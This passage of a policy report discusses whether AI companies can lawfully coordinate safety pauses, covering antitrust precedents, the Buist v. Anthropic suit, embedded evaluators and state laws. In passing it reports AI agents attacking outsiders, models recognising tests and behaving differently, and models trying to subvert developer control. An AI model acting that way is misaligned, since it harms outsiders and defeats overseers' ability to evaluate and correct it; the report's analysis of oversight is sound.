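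But these interruptions were short, and both companies kept selling other models. They show that a leading company can survive a delay of weeks or months, but not whether it could survive leaving the race. Google's autumn releases fit Anthropic's prediction that others will carry on if one company stops.

Anthropic's answer works better for the danger that someone will soon build a model that can design its successors, because one company's withdrawal may only change who builds it. It works less well for the danger that a company's own agents will attack outsiders, since the company can prevent those attacks by stopping. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would not have happened if OpenAI had not run the agents involved.

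The answer also assumes that the leader doesn't affect how fast the others move. In his response to Amodei's essay, thezvi argues that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to race too. A company that dropped out would remove some of that pressure, though probably not all. In the economic model of three competing companies, for example, when one adopted a safer pace, the other two slowed only part of the way.

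Any leading company could give the same answer as Anthropic. Felstead notes that each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be the most careful, and customers and governments can't easily tell which one is.

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also expects great benefits from the technology and thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Amodei therefore accepts that a company should sometimes stop alone, but he and Sinofsky still disagree about whether the danger is already great enough to justify stopping.

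In June, Anthropic had seemed willing to join a temporary pause if everyone else did. That offer is harder to interpret because two of Amodei's three reasons against pausing would still apply if every country took part. Thezvi wants Amodei to state plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. A company that would refuse such a pause has reasons besides fear of its rivals.

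### Accidents, higher standards and rivals' promises

OpenAI paused in the summer and in September, and Anthropic halted some of its training in August, each after trouble with its own models. Most companies in most industries stop a machine that has just injured someone, whatever their competitors are doing. These pauses therefore don't support the argument that a shared pledge lets companies be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

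Anthropic's six-week delay was not caused by an accident, according to Amodei, which makes it the best example of a company choosing to go slower for the sake of a higher standard. He didn't claim to be relying on a promise from OpenAI or Google, and Google was releasing new models when the delay began. If Anthropic lost ground, it did so without the assurance it had asked for in June.

Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic may have found it easier to wait when one of its closest competitors was also in difficulty. The dates fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if Anthropic waited because it had found thousands of security flaws and was about to face new shareholders.

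After Anthropic committed in September to admitting embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same commitment. This is the clearest case of a company following a rival's promise. Letting in a few outsiders is awkward and exposes some secrets, but it is less demanding than a pause because the company can keep training and selling its models. None of the pauses or delays of 2026 clearly began because a rival had promised to hold back too.

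A company could provide better evidence by citing a competitor's pause as a reason for starting or extending its own, and letting outsiders check that both had stopped. Anthropic's January deadline won't provide such evidence, because the company has tied its decision to its own progress on safety. If it starts training on time, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it did so because it had finished its safety work or because Google kept releasing models.

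## What competing companies may lawfully agree

American antitrust law lets a company be as cautious as it likes on its own, but limits what it may agree to with a competitor. If a company announced that it was pausing because its rivals had promised to pause too, the announcement would be the best evidence yet that shared pledges work, but it would also be evidence for anyone suing the companies for agreeing to hold back their products.

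### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, since a mill that promises its steel to one customer can't sell the same steel to another. The Supreme Court has therefore held since 1911 that section 1 prohibits only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

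The Justice Department can bring civil cases under section 1 and prosecute the worst offences as crimes, for which an executive may go to prison for up to ten years. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against the same conduct, and Felstead points out that a federal decision not to pursue a company doesn't bind the states.

Customers and competitors can also sue if an unlawful agreement has cost them money. A successful plaintiff collects three times the loss, plus legal fees, and each company in the conspiracy is liable for the whole amount. If an agreement between four companies cost their subscribers $100 million, the subscribers could collect all $300 million from any one of them. Federal law generally limits these damages to people who bought directly from a member of the conspiracy, as most chatbot subscribers have.

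### What counts as an agreement

Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top. He wanted them to require cheaper cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for films that had already played elsewhere, and to stop showing those films in double features. The distributors largely did so. Nobody produced evidence that they had discussed it with one another, but the Supreme Court still found an agreement, because each knew that the others had received the same invitation and that the plan depended on all of them.

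Similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to show an unlawful agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the big regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Their complaint quoted the head of one company as saying publicly that competing in another's territory might make a quick dollar but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. To get past the first stage of a lawsuit, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

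Competitors often have the same reasons for doing the same thing. If two AI companies read about a new kind of attack and each decides on its own to postpone a release, neither has violated section 1. One may also wait because it sees the other waiting, as long as they have no understanding between them.

Courts distinguish a common plan from a coincidence by looking for additional facts, called plus factors. One is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. This is a problem for supporters of shared pledges, because a company in an assurance game is careful only if it expects its rivals to be careful too. If two such companies held talks and then both postponed profitable releases, a court might infer an agreement partly because it would have made little sense for either to wait alone.

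A public offer to a competitor can lead to antitrust enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that his company would end its price war if the other publisher did too. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled the case in 2006. The FTC could act because its own statute, unlike section 1, doesn't require an accepted offer. Anthropic's conditional offer in June has a similar form, although it concerned safety instead of prices.

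### Automatic condemnation or a full hearing

Under the per se rule, courts condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, and do not hear the companies' justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, for example by producing something that none of them could offer alone. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that the companies could have gained the same benefit with a less restrictive agreement.

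An agreed pause looks much like a limit on output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. In that case, American universities had limited how many football games each could show on television. The Court agreed to hear their reasons because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules, but it still struck down the limit. AI companies would find it harder to get their reasons heard, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

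### Two cases in which competitors cited the public good

The closest precedent for a safety defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer, which ruled out competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do cheaper and worse work, producing buildings that endangered the public.

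The Supreme Court acknowledged that competition might lead some suppliers to sell inferior work, but it called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally gives the public better results, on safety as well as price, and judges could not exempt an industry that disagreed. Under the rule of reason, companies can argue only about an agreement's effects on competition.

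The Court did accept that some ethical rules might help competition, which leaves AI companies a partial defence. They could defend a common safety test as improving competition, because it would help customers compare the safety of two models. But the usual argument for a joint pause, that competition is making AI development too dangerous, is very close to the engineers' argument. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies.

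In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls for cars. In the 1950s the carmakers had agreed to share their patents on these controls without charge, which they presented as cooperation to clean the air. The department alleged that they were really avoiding competition, that they had agreed that none would fit or advertise a device before the others did, and that they had delayed equipment they could have installed sooner. The carmakers settled that autumn, before trial, without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls.

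The case was settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, but the alleged arrangement shows how a shared safety promise could go wrong. If companies must all adopt a safeguard on the same day, none gains by developing a better one early, and Amodei's race to the top can't begin. A pledge that sets a minimum and lets any company exceed it avoids much of this danger.

### When officials encourage an agreement

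AI companies made their 2023 pledges at the White House's invitation, but a government invitation doesn't exempt an agreement from antitrust law. In the 1930s, large oil companies arranged to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from lowering prices. When they were prosecuted for price-fixing, they argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials who had "winked at" the scheme did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining it and the companies had not used it.

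By the same reasoning, neither the 2023 announcement nor the White House accord of September 2026 would protect companies that privately agreed on release dates.

Companies have more freedom when they petition the government together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors' joint campaigns for legislation, even when the proposed law would hurt other businesses. AI companies may therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory pause or an antitrust exemption. They aren't protected if they agree to carry out the pause themselves while Congress considers the request.

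### From separate pledges to an agreed pause

Cooperation on safety becomes legally riskier the more it affects what companies sell and when. Separate public pledges carry the least risk. Anthropic's six-week delay is one, if the company made the decision alone, as it says. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators is another. It openly matched Anthropic's promise, and admitting evaluators doesn't reduce what either company sells.

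The July 2023 pledges also carry a fairly low antitrust risk. Seven companies accepted the same text at the same event, so a plaintiff could reasonably call it an agreement, but it would be much harder to show that it restrains trade. The text sets no prices, production limits or release dates, and each company decides for itself how much testing is enough. This vagueness makes the pledges safer legally but less reassuring to competitors. In the Seoul pledges of 2024, companies promised to withhold models with intolerable risks, but each defined that limit for its own models and could keep selling when another company stopped.

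Sharing information about threats, which the 2023 pledges also promised, carries a little more risk. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to do this, although Felstead found very few public details of how it works. According to Mondaq, the safest subjects include signs of an attack, weaknesses in models, incident reports and methods of defence. The riskier ones include capabilities, training budgets and release timing. A company that warns a rival about a flaw should not add that repairs will delay its next model until March, because the rival would learn it has less reason to hurry.

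Joint testing is easier to defend when each company still decides for itself what to release. Courts can also accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. Two companies that test each other's models could probably agree to keep a newly found flaw secret until both had fixed it. They might be able to defend a promise not to release the affected model during a two-week test, since early release could spoil the results. A promise to wait another six months out of caution would be much harder to connect to the test.

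Common release standards can help customers, but they can also keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring brought 230 people to a standards association's annual meeting to vote against allowing plastic pipe in an influential safety code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as ordinary lobbying, and one of the steel companies had to pay damages to a maker of plastic pipe. An AI standard written by the largest companies would carry a similar risk, and a greater one if those companies also agreed not to release any model that failed it.

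Of the ways companies can cooperate on safety, an agreed pause is the most exposed to an antitrust claim. Altman and Brockman's November proposal would be close to an agreed pause if companies adopted it by private agreement, because no company could cross a capability threshold without the agreed safeguards. They take much less antitrust risk by proposing it to the public and the government than they would by signing it with Anthropic and Google.

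### Four versions of a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023 how such a pause might work. In their scheme, companies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers learn of the danger and pause similar work. Researchers then study the capability and prepare safeguards, and the companies resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

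Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Felstead assesses the legal risk of the three that companies could set up themselves. He prefers the fourth, a legal duty to stop.

| Version | What makes the other companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Their own judgement and public pressure | Low, because they have no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | High, with possible per se condemnation |
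| Shared auditor | Each company's separate contract with the auditor | Lower, but still considerable |
| Legal requirement | A statute | Mostly gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Using a shared auditor may not avoid the problem, even though the companies sign nothing with one another. Suppose A, B and C each hire the same auditor, and A's model fails a test for help with making pathogens. The auditor informs B and C, whose contracts with the auditor require them to stop similar work, so A's failed test delays their products. As in *Interstate Circuit*, a court could find an agreement if each company signed because it knew that the others had accepted the same terms.

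A careful company therefore faces the dilemma that Felstead described, because the terms that make a pause dependable also help to prove an agreement. Inspection reports could reassure the company that everyone had stopped work, but a jury could also use them as evidence that the companies had carried out their plan. A penalty for resuming early would make it very hard to claim that each company had paused independently.

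Companies can avoid part of the dilemma by making their promises to someone other than a rival. A company could let outsiders confirm how long it had tested a model and publish the result. Competitors would then know what it had done, though not whether it would do the same next time. The company could also put a testing schedule into its contracts with customers, who could hold it to the schedule. These methods suit ordinary safety testing much better than a long halt, because each company would want to know before halting that the others would stay stopped.

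Felstead also considers why a company's chief lawyer might advise against a pause. Even if a court would eventually approve it, the company might first spend years defending itself against customers and state governments, while much of the benefit of a safer industry would go to other people.

### Ways to reduce the uncertainty

A company can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014, the department cleared a platform run by the security firm CyberPoint where companies could report cyberattacks to one another. Reviews can be quick. In 2020, the department and the FTC promised to answer requests related to the Covid pandemic within a week of receiving the necessary information. But a favourable letter doesn't stop customers or states from suing, and a company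 might hesitate to describe a plan to officials who could dislike it.

General guidance has similar limits. In April 2014 the two agencies said in a statement that antitrust law was unlikely to prevent a properly designed exchange of technical information about cybersecurity threats. That is a good model for warnings about AI, according to Mondaq, but it doesn't settle what companies can agree about the pace of development. Courts may find such a statement persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. An agency can explain an exemption that Congress has made, as the FTC did in January 2025 with the one for workers who organise, but it can't create one.

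The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and later opened a joint public inquiry into replacing them, which may lead to clearer guidance. Several respondents asked for protection for safety work between AI companies. Felstead notes that Anthropic had asked another federal agency for guidance on the subject in 2024. The old guidelines, from 2000, gave some assurance to companies that pooled their research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with theirs. Two AI companies working together might meet that test, but a pause that included every leading developer could not. A pause that left out three of them might not slow the race.

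The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection, because it also applies in private lawsuits. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies within 90 days of making their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, so the $300 million in the earlier example would fall to $100 million. Congress extended the act to standards organisations in 2004, but not to the companies that take part in them. The act suits a joint laboratory for safety tests, but not an agreement to hold products back.

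The strongest existing protection comes from the Defense Production Act. Under section 708, the government can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, which the act defines broadly. The attorney general must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records, and a company that acts within the agreement has a defence in antitrust cases. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

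AI companies could perhaps use the same procedure to agree on shared security work or even a short pause. But Congress wrote the act mainly to help the country obtain supplies, so using it to slow production would invite a legal challenge. The government would also have to want the companies to coordinate, and President Trump has rejected their calls for regulation (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Congress would have to pass any new exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

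### The same agreements in Europe

Companies that sell AI in Europe must also follow EU competition law. *AI & Antitrust*, a 2021 article by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examines how that law would apply to cooperation on responsible AI. It identifies tensions between the law and several forms of cooperation that researchers had recommended, and suggests ways to reduce those tensions.

The central rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. European judges have held that a single meeting can be enough to establish a concerted practice. A company that had listened to a rival's release plans would therefore find it harder to defend itself by arguing that it had never agreed to anything.

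Europe is more open to justifications. Article 101 allows an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In principle, companies can make this argument even for an agreement whose purpose is to limit competition, although it rarely succeeds. The EU also exempts many joint research projects automatically. Felstead quotes the 2023 regulation's reasoning that such projects are most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. For competitors, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is 25 per cent or less, a limit that the leading AI companies together might well exceed.

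The European Commission has also punished conduct much like that alleged in the smog case. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The three had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted that carmakers could work together on the technology, but objected to their agreement not to compete on how well it cleaned.

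### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, in breach of section 1, and ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

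According to Stan, the complaint alleges that the companies' deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the essay that day, and the plaintiffs treat those responses as acceptance.

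Altman wrote in reply that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and promised to admit independent evaluators as Anthropic had. Hassabis was less definite. He said the essay pointed in the right direction but "the details need working through", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

The plaintiffs take OpenAI's response to Amodei's request for a waiver as confirmation of their position. On 14 September Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI didn't need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. The next day Lehane disclosed the company's talks with Anthropic and Google. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared the talks to airlines helping each other with safety. Earlier that month Lehane had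 written that OpenAI would work with other companies on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

The complaint cites this sequence as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead. But a cautious company may also ask for legal permission before it agrees to anything, and may start with work it believes is already lawful. An OpenAI spokesperson said the talks grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body under federal oversight. The Bloomberg account in Asianet Newsable suggested that the talks did not cover a slowdown. If so, Lehane confirmed that the companies were talking, but not that they had made the agreement alleged in the complaint.

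The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' fears are false, and they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The complaint's main legal argument, which follows *Professional Engineers*, is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

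That argument is strong if the companies made an agreement about pace. *Interstate Circuit* helps the plaintiffs somewhat, because Amodei's rivals all knew that he wanted the whole industry to act together. But the letter in that case contained requests for specific terms, which the distributors then carried out. Amodei's rivals named no rate of progress, date or model to delay. Under *Twombly*, the companies can argue that each was worried about its own models, and that sharing an opinion about the industry isn't a promise to act on it.

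Later events are also ambiguous. Google and Anthropic both released new models that autumn, which is some evidence that they had not agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs could answer that the models would have been better without the agreement. They might also want to know what the companies said to each other before Anthropic's six-week delay, but acting soon after a rival doesn't prove an agreement.

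The plaintiffs' claim of harm is also weak. They allege that subscribers get less for their money when their chatbot improves more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose ten million people pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that slower progress made their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less over six months. They would have lost $60 million, which the court would triple to $180 million. But the jury would have to reach the 5 per cent figure by comparing real models with better ones that nobody built. The plaintiffs also sued within a week of the essay, before subscribers could have noticed much difference.

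The case against SpaceXAI may be the weakest. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis credited to ChatGPT-5.6, describes an alleged working group that had operated since July and notes that SpaceXAI seems less closely connected to it than the other three companies. An AI-written commentary carries little legal authority, but Lehane's account of the talks also mentioned only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs would have to rely more heavily on Musk's public support for Amodei.

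SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its part to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge has since refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling did not decide whether the four companies had agreed to slow down.

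## Whether outside checks or law can make pledges hold

Companies in other industries made joint safety promises decades before AI companies did. American chemical makers relied mainly on the promise itself, while nuclear operators added inspections. A federal regulator could also shut the nuclear plants if the inspections failed.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared public anger and stricter laws, and in 1988 their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes of practice on preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. They mostly reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel members that ignored the codes.

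The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which plants must declare their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same industry. Many chemical makers did not belong to the association, so King and Lenox had a comparison group, which the AI pledges lack. Members started out dirtier than non-members, and joining did not speed up their improvement; if anything, they improved more slowly.

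King and Lenox think members lagged behind because the programme had no sanctions. A company could share the programme's good name and leave the expense to others. Their comparison would miss any benefit to the whole industry, but such a benefit wouldn't explain the lag.

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both published in 2013, complicate the result. The first followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for companies having chosen to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants. The second found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. The results may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies will be most likely to keep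 pledges that also protect their own business.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, describes its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks observing a plant, and INPO grades it. Chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare with everyone else's.

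Poor grades can also cost an operator money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. If an accident at one reactor is expensive enough, federal law makes all reactor operators help pay for it, so each has a financial interest in the others' competence.

INPO still needed government enforcement. It criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then severely criticised Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan, and the company's top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply over the following two decades, but it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare with, and the NRC was also tightening its oversight.

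AI companies share some of these conditions. Only a handful work at the frontier, and a disaster at one could lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. But most electricity companies of the 1980s had regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer couldn't use what he saw to take the host's customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers. Their pledges also don't include a common grade that an insurer could use, and no federal agency licenses frontier models as the NRC licenses reactors. Officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market in 2026, but that is very different from regularly inspecting every company against the same rules.

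### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies can't easily inspect their rivals, so they have turned to outsiders. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He wanted them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished models themselves.

Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why this is too late or too narrow. A model may do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and a tester can't see these by questioning the model. The model may also recognise a test and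 behave differently. Apollo argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so final tests could not have caught them.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. It was the first company to admit evaluators on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it will generally try to share such details when they are really necessary for an assessment.

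METR publishes its findings itself. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

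In its assessment of 5 November, METR used this access to tell the public something only insiders could have known, but the public had to take much of it on trust. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's public promise. They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and estimated from this that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

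OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's terms, set out in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), are tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
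| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions in set categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which reports these terms, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

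Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even if both points are true, a competitor deciding how far to trust OpenAI has to judge by the access that assessors have now.

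Outside checks are also weaker when the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. METR took no payment for its November assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admitted when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

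METR's independence is also open to question. SE Gyges (2026) notes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that METR shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse the audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties itself, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

The more serious objection in the same essay is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Evaluators can embarrass a company, but they can't stop a training run or block a release, so they make cheating easier to detect without adding a penalty beyond bad publicity. That could be enough for companies that only need reassurance about one another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is unusually well placed to provide it, but protecting each company's secrets limits what METR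 can tell the other.

### The White House Accord

By then, both companies had also promised the government outside assessment. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four of the six had made the first White House pledges in July 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection had also made the 2023 pledges but did not sign the accord.

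The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which uses another name for the agreement, describes four commitments. Companies must have strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and an internal team with the power to implement those controls. They must also hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and study the auditor's reports.

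The auditor and the board committee are the main additions to the 2023 pledges, which named no outside verifier and left senior managers free to ignore test results. A director who has read a critical report will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. But each company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The auditor also checks whether the company follows its own procedures, so a company could pass while its models became more dangerous.

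The libertarian Cato Institute likes this flexibility and thinks the FTC could punish a company that broke its public promise. An auditor's report would help the FTC do so, because one of the main obstacles to enforcing the 2023 pledges was showing that a company had broken them. Cato also complains that the agreement doesn't make clear when the government may intervene or with what powers. OpenAI has cited the Accord as a reason for its new assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the Accord may have had some effect within seven weeks. But Altman had promised evaluators before the Accord.

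### California and New York

Two American states have made some published promises legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

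The law's main innovation is to require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer doesn't, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Following a safety framework like those promised in Seoul thus becomes a legal duty, at least for developers within California's jurisdiction.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is closely modelled on the California law. It gives companies 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a tougher version, with penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk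 of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the final terms with legislators.

These penalties are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Fortune reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A lawsuit may hurt more than the fine, because it can expose internal documents and alarm customers. States are willing to sue. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control".

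A bigger limit is that each company writes the framework it has to obey. Neither law sets the capability at which a company must stop, and a company can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. So the penalty for breaking a promise can encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees the first as written for the law and the second as "for real". thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a list of complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that the legal version has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, the enforceable version leaves out one of the most important parts of Anthropic's promise.

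The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would deal with this problem by having verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department judge both whether the largest developers' frameworks are good enough and whether the companies follow them. These details come from *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in amuseonx's conservative newsletter that raises concerns about who will control the verifiers.

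### Amodei's three steps and five principles

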